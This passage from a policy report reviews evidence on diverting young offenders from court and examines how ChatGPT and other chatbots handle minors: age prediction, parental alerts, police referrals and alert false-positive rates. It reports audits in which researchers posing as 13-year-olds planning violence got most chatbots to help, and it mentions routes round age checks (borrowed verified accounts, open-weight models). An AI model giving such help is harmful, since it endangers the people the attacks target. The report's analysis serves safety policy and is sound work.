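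The 30 per cent figure for informal diversion is much less certain. Keenan and colleagues rated three of the four randomised trials in their review as low quality and rated their confidence in the result two out of five. They also tested whether small studies had inflated the average effect across all outcomes, including friendships and stigma. One test reduced that effect from 0.44 standard deviations to 0.25, and another reduced it to 0.11, which was not statistically different from zero. They still concluded that publication bias was unlikely to explain the benefit, and other tests supported them, but I would treat 30 per cent as optimistic.

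There is little British evidence. The three UK studies of formal diversion found almost no average effect, but the result is compatible with a reoffending rate of about 40 to 58 per cent, against a baseline of 50 per cent. The only English study of informal diversion found a small benefit that could be due to chance. The Youth Justice Board's *Evidence Pack Targeted Prevention and Diversion* (2026) accepts that diversion has significant benefits but describes the evidence as limited and based mainly on American studies and older reviews. About three-quarters of the trials that Petrosino's team included date from before 1990.

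### Why doing less can work better

Labelling theory, the most familiar explanation, predicts that informal diversion, which leaves no criminal record, will work better than a formal caution. The reviews show that pattern, but they are comparing separate studies of different children. Nearly half the studies of informal diversion included only first-time offenders, compared with about one in seven studies of formal diversion.

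Court may also bring a teenager into contact with more experienced offenders. Only one study in Keenan's review measured how many delinquent friends young people had, and in that study diversion greatly reduced the number.

Some of the benefit may appear only in official records, because police may watch a teenager with a court record more closely and so catch them more often for the same behaviour. Five of the trials in Petrosino's review asked the young people about their offending. Those who had gone through the system admitted to somewhat more, which suggests a real effect, but the difference was not statistically significant.

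Net-widening is another reason to do less. Petrosino and colleagues warn that their results do not support offering diversion programmes to juveniles whom the authorities would otherwise have left alone. Without the programme, those children would have no official contact, so they have no court case to avoid. Wilson and colleagues also describe how a child who misses a counselling appointment can break the conditions of the diversion and end up in the justice system over an offence that police could have dropped.

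If diversion harms children by labelling them, a voluntary programme that leaves no record should be harmless. But if the harm comes from net-widening, even a friendly programme can hurt children it should not have reached. Cyber Choices accepts children whom nobody would have prosecuted, so net-widening is more of a concern there than labelling.

Neither theory shows that teenagers should get no help. In Petrosino's review, diversion with services such as family counselling had a larger advantage over court than simple release did. Wilson's team found eight evaluations that tested both kinds of diversion against the same comparison group. The results slightly favoured adding services, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

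### Re-Frame's unexpected result

The Re-Frame trial tested whether a programme helps once police have decided to divert someone. In *Re-Frame Efficacy Trial Report*, Coulton, Hendrie and Gannon (2026) followed 364 people aged 10 to 17 whom police in four parts of England had found with class B or C drugs, mostly cannabis. The researchers randomly assigned 184 to two 45- to 60-minute sessions with a drugs worker. The other 180 had a single routine conversation, with advice and details of local services.

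| Outcome after six months | Re-Frame | Single conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any offence in police records | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| Average number of recorded offences | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| Any self-reported offence | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Share of days without drugs | 76.7% | 79.9% |

The Re-Frame group did slightly worse on all four measures. After adjustment, its rate of recorded offences was 41 per cent higher, but the confidence interval ran from 6 per cent lower to 112 per cent higher. The programme may have had no effect, and the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. The trial would have needed about 2,400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 14 per cent cut in the share who offended.

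WithYou, the charity that designed and ran Re-Frame, writes in *The diversion is the intervention* (2026) that the results "aren't what we expected". It suggests that most participants did not see their cannabis use as a problem and that two sessions may be too few to change behaviour. Three-quarters of participants had no recorded offence in the six months before the trial, so there was little offending to prevent.

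Some of WithYou's other comments do not fit the data. The share of drug-free days rose by 9.5 percentage points in the Re-Frame group and by 11.9 in the single-conversation group, yet WithYou says that the full programme reduced drug use more. It also calls the group's overall reoffending rate of 26 per cent "well below the national benchmark" of 32.5 per cent. But the trial lasted six months while the national figure covers a year, and the benchmark uses the same wrong comparison group as the Cyber Choices figures.

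WithYou mainly suggests that being diverted may itself help, whatever the sessions contain. That is plausible and fits the reviews, but this trial could not test it because both groups avoided court. The Youth Endowment Fund's *Re-Frame* also distinguishes the effect of being diverted from the effect of the sessions. The Fund still regards diversion as promising but does not plan to evaluate Re-Frame further.

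Re-Frame also shows that police records miss much ordinary youth crime. Across both groups, 64.5 per cent of questionnaire respondents admitted to an offence in the six months, while police had recorded one for 25.8 per cent of participants. The gap is probably much wider for hacking.

### The Dutch trial of Halt

A larger trial in the Netherlands should give a clearer answer. Halt, the organisation that also runs the short version of the Dutch programme for young hackers, deals with about 15,000 young people a year. Common reasons for referral are shoplifting, vandalism, public drunkenness and truancy, according to *Effectiveness, working mechanisms, and implementation of youth-initiated mentoring for juvenile delinquents*.

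van Delft, van der Laan and colleagues, in *The Effectiveness of the Dutch Juvenile Diversion Program Halt*, set out a plan to randomise 1,300 young people aged 12 to 17. Half go through the usual Halt programme and half get no further intervention. All of them answer questions about their offending at the start, after 100 days and after a year, and the researchers check police and court records after two years.

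This comparison is closer to doing nothing than Re-Frame's was. If the two groups reoffend at the same rate, Halt's conversations, apologies and assignments add little to the effect of getting caught and referred. With 650 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect a fall in self-reported offending from 30 to about 23 per cent. It could easily miss an effect as small as the 14 per cent average in the formal diversion review.

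The trial does not appear to have reported results yet. MedPath's *Effectiveness of the Justice Diversion Halt-intervention*, a copy of the trial's registration from 2025, lists it as active but no longer recruiting, and the wider evaluation of Halt continues until 2028. The researchers excluded anyone in Hack_Right or another programme, Respect Online, so even a clear result would be indirect evidence about young hackers.

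### Prison visits, therapy and mentoring

The best-known programme that made things worse is Scared Straight, which began in the United States in the 1970s. Teenagers visit a prison, where inmates describe life inside, often in a frightening way. In a separate Campbell review, Anthony Petrosino and colleagues pooled seven randomised trials of such visits and found that the visits raised the odds of offending by about 70 per cent. If 33 per cent of teenagers would have offended without a visit, about 46 per cent would offend after one. The trials are old and mostly small, but nothing in them suggests that the visits help. Police visits to young hackers are much gentler, though officers do mention prison. Nobody has tested those visits in a randomised trial.

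The evidence on family therapy has become less encouraging. Multisystemic Therapy had a large long-term effect on high-risk American teenagers, but when Peter Fonagy and other researchers tested it with 684 families in England, they found no lasting advantage over the usual services. The usual services in England may have been better than those the American comparison group received, which would make them harder for the therapy to improve on.

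Cognitive-behavioural programmes teach people to notice the thoughts that lead up to an offence and to practise responding differently. Nana Landenberger and Mark Lipsey pooled 58 studies of adult and juvenile offenders and found that the programmes reduced reoffending from about 40 to 30 per cent on average. The effect was larger than most of the diversion reviews found, but many participants were in prison or on probation. Higher-risk offenders also benefited more, so a 13-year-old who guessed a friend's password would have much less to gain.

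A Campbell review led by Patrick Tolan found that mentoring has a modest benefit on average, but that results differ widely between programmes. Some Halt staff now use a version in which young people get support from a trusted adult in their own circle. This could suit a teenager who distrusts officials, but the researchers studying it have so far published only their study plan. *Letting Work What Works* counts only ten programmes available in the Netherlands that a national committee has certified as having at least initial signs of preventing youth crime.

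It is also unclear which of these services a diversion scheme should include. Mallion's team found signs of larger reductions where schemes offered help with drugs, family or school, but only in a few studies. Keenan's team found that no particular component, including therapy and casework, predicted better results.

### Whether the findings carry over to teenagers who offend alone with AI

Few if any of the young people in these studies can have been hackers, because many of the trials took place before the web existed. Current diversion also deals mostly with other crimes. The Youth Justice Legal Centre's *New Youth Justice Diversion Statistics* puts violence at 33 per cent of the offences that lead to diversion nationally. The results can still apply to young hackers if diversion works for the same reasons with them.

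A criminal record may do particular damage to a teenager who hopes to work in computer security, where employers need to trust staff with sensitive systems. Family relationships may also matter more. Keenan and colleagues cite a Norwegian study in which young people valued a diversion scheme for drug offences mainly because it helped them regain their parents' trust. The parents of a boy who offends at home are also best placed to notice if he starts again.

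Most proven reoffending among Cyber Choices participants was ordinary crime, so measures that reduce ordinary youth offending should also reduce much of theirs.

AI could make young computer offenders more like the teenagers in these studies. If AI agents make technical hacking possible for impulsive teenagers, more of the young people police catch will have the poor impulse control that cognitive-behavioural programmes try to improve.

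One good argument against diversion is that it may depend on a credible chance of getting caught again. Wilson and colleagues note that a mild response can leave a teenager feeling that they "got away with it". A shoplifter has to go back into a shop, where staff may recognise them, but a hacker can return to the same laptop that evening with little chance of anyone noticing. Going to court would not make detection more likely, though, so this argument supports better supervision more than prosecution.

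The effect on friendships is harder to predict. A teenager who learned to hack from a chatbot may have no delinquent friends, in which case diversion cannot help by separating the teenager from them. But that teenager could also be harmed most by meeting experienced offenders at court or in custody, which would make diversion more valuable. Group workshops carry a similar risk because a solitary hacker could meet other hackers there for the first time, while one-to-one visits avoid this.

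A more serious difficulty is that these reviews mostly count how many people reoffend, not how much harm they do. A shoplifter who steals again does limited damage, but one teenager with a capable AI agent could shut down a company, so a small change in the number of reoffenders could matter a great deal, in either direction. Researchers would struggle to measure such a change. At the 0.58 per cent rate of proven hacking offences in the Cyber Choices data, a 14 per cent cut would mean one fewer recorded offender for every 1,200-plus participants. If 30 per cent of participants actually commit some computer offence afterwards, the same cut would mean one fewer offender for every 24 participants.

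The case for keeping minor first offences out of court probably applies to AI-assisted offences too, because it depends more on records, schooling and family than on the type of crime, though the sizes of the effects may well differ. For a 14-year-old who used an AI agent to get into the school network and did little damage, I think the evidence favours a warning and a conversation with the parents over prosecution. The evidence gives almost no guidance on a 17-year-old who keeps breaking into companies while on bail, since only two of the 36 studies in the formal diversion review focused on repeat offenders.

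## Age checks and other safeguards in AI products

Police visits and diversion schemes can start only after someone has noticed a teenager. An AI company could step in earlier, during the first conversation about an attack. But most of the youth rules at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, protect minors from harmful content. A few could stop a minor from hurting other people, and nearly all of those are about violence. The company's lists of risks to under-18s leave out computer crime.

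OpenAI's rules matter more than most because ChatGPT was the most popular chatbot among American teenagers in a Pew Research Center study cited in NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026). Nearly a third of teenagers used a chatbot every day.

### How ChatGPT decides who is a minor

ChatGPT's minimum age is 13. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a version with extra protections. The company automatically gives this version to users who say they are 13 to 17 or whose age its software estimates to be under 18.

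ChatGPT's age prediction software can override the birth date a user entered. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the software may base its estimate on the topics a person discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT, how they use the account and how long the account has existed. The estimate can change, so an account may move into the teen version long after its owner signed up. The owner gets an email and can usually keep using ChatGPT without proving their age.

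If the software mistakes an adult for a minor, the adult can verify their age through Persona, an outside company that asks for a live selfie, an identity document or both. Persona deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate.

OpenAI says its age prediction is "not perfect" but gives no accuracy figure. Estimating age from a selfie is also imprecise. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that the best face-analysis software it tested misjudged ages by about three years on average, too much to reliably separate 17-year-olds from 18-year-olds.

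Age rules vary by company. Anthropic has required Claude users to be at least 18. In 2025, Google began opening Gemini to children under 13 through parent-managed accounts, and in November of that year Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended chats with its characters. A ban is simpler than a separate version for minors, but a 15-year-old who gets past it receives the same answers as an adult.

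### Rules against harm to teenagers and harm by them

The table sorts OpenAI's main rules by the person they chiefly protect.

| Rule | Applies to | Chiefly protects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less gore, sexual or violent roleplay, and content on extreme dieting | Under-18s | The teenager |
| Break reminders after 90 minutes' use in three hours | Under-18s | The teenager |
| Alerts to parents about acute distress | Under-18s with a linked parent | The teenager |
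| No practical details about weapons or security systems | Under-18s | Other people |
| Less detail about past mass attacks | Everyone | Other people |
| Ending chats that fixate on violence | Everyone | Other people |
| Alerts to parents when OpenAI closes an account over violence | Under-18s with a linked parent | Other people |
| Referral to the police | Everyone | Other people |

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced three of these rules, which cover weapons, past attacks and ending chats. It may also pause an account after several such chats, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026).

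OpenAI's weapons rule for ChatGPT is unusual because it depends on the user's age. Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026) reports that the rule covers even teenagers whose questions look harmless and who have shown no violent intent. ChatGPT withholds weapons details from adults only after warning signs. OpenAI described the rule more tentatively than much of the coverage did. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) quotes the company as "working to apply" the stricter limits to people it predicts are under 18.

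It is unclear whether "security systems" includes computer security. The announcement was about preventing violence, so OpenAI probably meant things like alarms and locks.

OpenAI relies on rules against hacking that apply to users of all ages. Its usage policies cover illicit activity, destroying property or systems, and attempts to get around its safeguards. The company has started to publish tests of how its models treat under-18s, but they cover areas such as self-harm, eating disorders, violence, age-restricted goods and sexual content. The published tests therefore don't show whether ChatGPT responds differently to a 14-year-old who wants to break into a school network than to an adult who wants to do the same.

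The teen version warns users before they upload private or sensitive images. This protects a girl who is about to share a picture of herself, but it may do nothing when a boy uploads a classmate's yearbook photo, because the photo isn't sensitive until he alters it.

### When parents and police find out

Parents can link their account to their child's, which lets them change some settings but not read the conversations. If software and human reviewers detect signs of acute distress, OpenAI may alert the parents and tell them only what they need to keep the child safe. OpenAI accepts that some alerts will be false alarms, which it thinks is better than staying silent. When it introduced the controls, it was also considering contacting the emergency services if it detected a threat to life and could not reach a parent.

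Since July 2026, parents have received alerts about accounts closed over violence. The system does nothing for families who never link their accounts. *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (Axios, 2025) reported at the launch that teenagers could turn the controls off. *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* (Brinsa) mentions a test in which two of four linked parents received no warning during deliberately high-risk conversations. With only four accounts, the true failure rate could be from about 7 to 93 per cent.

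OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how a conversation can lead to a police referral. Software flags a conversation, and a trained reviewer reads it in context. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, close the account or pass the case to investigators, who assess the risk against structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, even if the user has not named a target, a method or a time.

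That flexibility came after OpenAI did not alert the police about a user who later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI closed the person's account in June 2025. Its reviewers had considered telling the police, but OpenAI told a Canadian minister that they had seen no credible and imminent planning. The company has since said that it would refer the same account to the police today, according to The Logic, a Canadian news outlet. It also found that the attacker had opened a second account after the ban.

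OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline for this number. It did not publish how many referrals involved minors or how many led the police to a real danger. As a rough comparison, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 28 emergency requests for user data from governments in the first half of the year. OpenAI now seems to contact the police far more often than the police contact OpenAI with emergency requests.

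OpenAI reports sexual images of children through a separate route, and in much larger numbers. It sent 126,597 reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the same six months, about 700 a day. Some could concern pupils who tried to make sexual images of classmates, but the published total does not separate users by age.

Other companies also refer users to the police. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* that a Florida woman faces a felony charge after Anthropic reported violent ideas she had shared with Claude. She is an adult, but a similar referral about a 15-year-old could lead to prosecution before anyone was harmed. Research on diversion gives some reason to avoid that when a warning would be enough.

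### What the law requires

California's chatbot law requires companies to have safeguards for teenagers, remind them every three hours that they are talking to an AI, and publish safety protocols, according to eWeek's *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT*. The law took effect in January 2026 and covers companion chatbots, meaning those that can meet a user's social needs. Its specific duties towards minors apply when a company knows a user is a minor, so the law does not itself require companies to check users' ages.

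Britain's Online Safety Act requires services that publish pornography, including AI tools that generate it, to use "highly effective" age checks to keep children out. In November 2025 the regulator, Ofcom, fined the operator of a nudification site £50,000 for having no such checks. The law aims to protect children from pornography, but it may also stop some pupils from using such tools to make fake nudes. Australian industry codes, due to apply from March 2026, will require age checks before AI companion chatbots give users sexual or self-harm material.

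These rules mainly limit what minors see, and none of the duties described here deals with minors who want help with hacking. OpenAI has asked European lawmakers to require age checks that preserve privacy, along with safety policies for under-18s. The company already has both, so complying would cost its rivals more. The proposal would also make it harder for teenagers to avoid one chatbot's restrictions by switching to another.

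### Audits with accounts posing as minors

Working with CNN, the Center for Countering Digital Hate tested ten chatbots by having researchers pose as 13-year-old boys who seemed to be planning violence. Eight of the ten were willing to help, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused most of the time, but only Claude reliably discouraged the supposed attackers. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that Perplexity helped in 100 per cent of its responses and Meta AI in 97 per cent.

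Claude did best, although Anthropic bars minors and so has no youth version. Its refusals must therefore have come from guardrails that apply to everyone, which is some evidence that a product's general rules matter more than its teen settings.

Gizmodo found the audit limited in scope and statistical rigour. The audit also measured whether chatbots would help, not whether their help gave the boy anything he couldn't have found with a search engine. To isolate the effect of a youth setting, auditors would have to send the same requests from accounts that appear to belong to adults.

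An earlier audit by the same organisation used an account for a fake 13-year-old. At that time, PBS reported, ChatGPT accepted any birth date a user typed, and Common Sense Media rated it a "moderate risk" for teenagers. In October 2026 Common Sense Media tested the new teen version and called it an "unacceptable risk", with failures in five areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). A year of added protections is unlikely to have made ChatGPT more dangerous. The two ratings are probably not comparable, because the testers may have set harder tests or expected more from a product sold as suitable for teenagers.

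Researchers could fairly easily audit how much help with hacking AI products give users of different ages. They could set up accounts for users aged 14, 17 and 30, send the same requests about a practice network from each, and compare the answers. They should use the accounts for some weeks first, because age prediction depends partly on account activity.

### Who ends up in the teen version

Suppose a chatbot has a million users, including 100,000 minors. Its software detects 90 per cent of the minors and mistakes 5 per cent of the adults for minors. These rates are invented because OpenAI has published none.

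| | Treated as minors | Treated as adults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 minors | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| 900,000 adults | 45,000 | 855,000 |

A third of the 135,000 restricted accounts belong to adults, even though the software classifies 94.5 per cent of all users correctly. The proportion depends heavily on how many users are minors. If only 30,000 of the million were under 18, adults would make up nearly two-thirds of the restricted accounts.

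If a company sets its software to restrict accounts on weaker evidence that the user is a minor, it will catch more minors but also inconvenience more adults. This is reasonable for rules about gore or homework, because a misjudged adult loses little and can show Persona a document to prove their age.

The 10,000 missed minors are a bigger problem for preventing crime, because they may not be a random tenth of the minors. A 16-year-old who programs until three in the morning and asks about servers could easily look like an adult software developer. Teenagers who want restricted answers also have the most reason to pose as adults. Age prediction might therefore work worst on the young people most likely to attempt a serious attack, though nobody has published data that could confirm this.

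### Why most alerts about rare harm would be false

Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 minors are planning serious harm. Suppose also that a filter reads all the minors' conversations, catches 90 per cent of those planning harm and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest.

The filter produces 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is correct. It catches 90 per cent of the dangerous teenagers, but there are only ten of them, and it wrongly flags 1 per cent of the 99,990 harmless ones. Catching the tenth dangerous teenager would barely change the result. For half the alerts to be correct, the filter could flag only about one harmless teenager in 11,000.

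If the filter wrongly flagged a random 1 per cent of the harmless teenagers each month, about 11,400 of them would have triggered at least one false alert within a year. In practice, the filter would probably flag the same teenagers repeatedly, such as those who write horror stories or enjoy war games.

Human review helps a lot. If reviewers kept 8 of the 9 true alerts and dismissed 95 per cent of the false ones, they would pass on 58 cases, about one in seven of them real. But reviewing every alert for 15 minutes would take about 250 hours to find those eight teenagers. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who could not keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages.

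The Tumbler Ridge case adds pressure to report more users to the police. In hindsight, OpenAI should obviously have reported the account in that case. At the time, reviewers could not know which users would act, and any threshold low enough to include that account would also have led OpenAI to report other people who were never going to hurt anyone.

Hacking presents nearly the reverse problem, because most alerts would be accurate but of almost no use to police. In the Dutch national survey, 7 per cent of minors had committed a cyber-dependent offence in the past year. If all of them discussed it with a chatbot, the same filter would produce 6,300 true alerts and 930 false ones per 100,000 minors, so 87 per cent would be right. But most would concern something like logging in to a friend's account, which police seldom pursue.

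### Refusing, explaining, redirecting or alerting

These numbers are a reason for a company to match its response to how certain it is that a flag is correct. If 99 in 100 flags are wrong, the filter should trigger a response that does little damage to people flagged by mistake. A harmless teenager loses ten seconds reading a paragraph about the law, while a visit from the police could frighten the whole family.

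Refusing everyone is better than refusing only minors when a request has hardly any legitimate use, such as a request to make a nude picture of a real person without their consent or to break into a named company's network without permission. A general refusal does not depend on guessing ages, so it also covers the 10,000 missed minors and unskilled adults such as the man in Ethiopia. OpenAI took this approach to the topic of past mass attacks, applying its limits "regardless of a user's age".

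Much of computer security is harder to separate into safe and harmful information, because defenders need the same knowledge as attackers. If AI products refused to discuss it with anyone, they would obstruct professionals and leave software less secure. Refusing only minors would avoid those problems but shut out many of the teenagers whom Cyber Choices tries to encourage. OpenAI says that it wants to avoid both treating teenagers as adults and condescending to them, and a ban on the whole subject would be condescending.

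The target is probably a better dividing line. A chatbot could help a 15-year-old attack a practice system built for the purpose and refuse to help anyone attack a system that belongs to someone else. Users can lie about whose system it is, but an AI agent has to connect to the target to do its work, so the company has more to check than it does with a typed question.

Explaining the law will mainly help teenagers who do not already know it. Suggesting legal ways to practise hacking also gives teenagers something to do next, which a bare refusal does not. OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens already does something similar with homework. When a teenager seems to want a shortcut, it can redirect them to a mode that works through the problem step by step. A chatbot could likewise respond to a request for help breaking into a school network by offering a legal hacking exercise. A bored or curious teenager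 might well accept, but one who wants revenge on a particular teacher probably would not.

Alerting someone should be the last resort, and for most hacking a parent is a better choice than the police. A parent can talk to the teenager that evening and watch what happens next, without creating a record. But some homes are dangerous. Relatives had abused four of the ten hackers whom Martineau and colleagues interviewed, and an alert could have made things worse for boys like them. That is a good reason for a trained person to review each case before anyone contacts the family.

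Police referral makes sense when the danger is serious and imminent, as with a credible plan to kill someone. For computer crime, the nearest equivalent would be an ongoing cyberattack on a hospital. OpenAI's published test does not clearly cover such an attack, because the test concerns harm to others and is part of a policy written around violence.

### Privacy

To predict people's ages, a company has to analyse what they talk about and when, even if they are adults who have done nothing wrong. OpenAI says openly that it puts teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom when they conflict. In the invented example above, 45,000 adults would have to either give an outside company a selfie or a document, or accept the teen version.

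Deleting the images after a week reduces the risk, but the conversations may be more revealing. Brinsa reports that in Character.AI's bankruptcy, a bidder offered $10 million for a package that included the app and its users' chat histories. The deal depended on not asking the users again.

A teenager who believes a chatbot reports to parents may stop confiding in it or move to one that does not, and then nobody gets a warning. Companies can limit this risk by publishing exactly what triggers an alert and keeping the list short.

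### False ages and open-weight models

Age prediction has made a false birth date much less useful than it was when ChatGPT relied on the age users gave. A teenager can still avoid age prediction by using a parent's or older brother's verified account, because OpenAI stops running it on an account once the owner has verified their age. The account would stay in the adult version even if the conversations began to sound like a child's. Rechecking verified accounts would close this gap, but it would remove the main privacy benefit OpenAI offers people who verify.

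Age checks don't apply to open-weight models that people run on their own computers. OpenAI has published teen safety policies that outside developers can build into their products, but a teenager who downloads a model has no reason to install them. AISI found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones at hacking, so the guardrails on a new commercial model may restrict access to a particular ability for only about that long.

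A delay of a few months still gives defenders time to fix their systems. Small obstacles can also matter. Refusals interrupted half of the AI users in RAND's first trial, and forum members complained that methods for bypassing guardrails soon stopped working. A determined 17-year-old will probably still find and run a suitable model.

Some websites run open-weight models for their customers, who then don't even have to install one. Lawmakers could apply the same age rules to these sites as to ChatGPT, since the sites have accounts, payments and owners. If a teenager runs a model on a computer at home, their family may be the only people in a position to notice.
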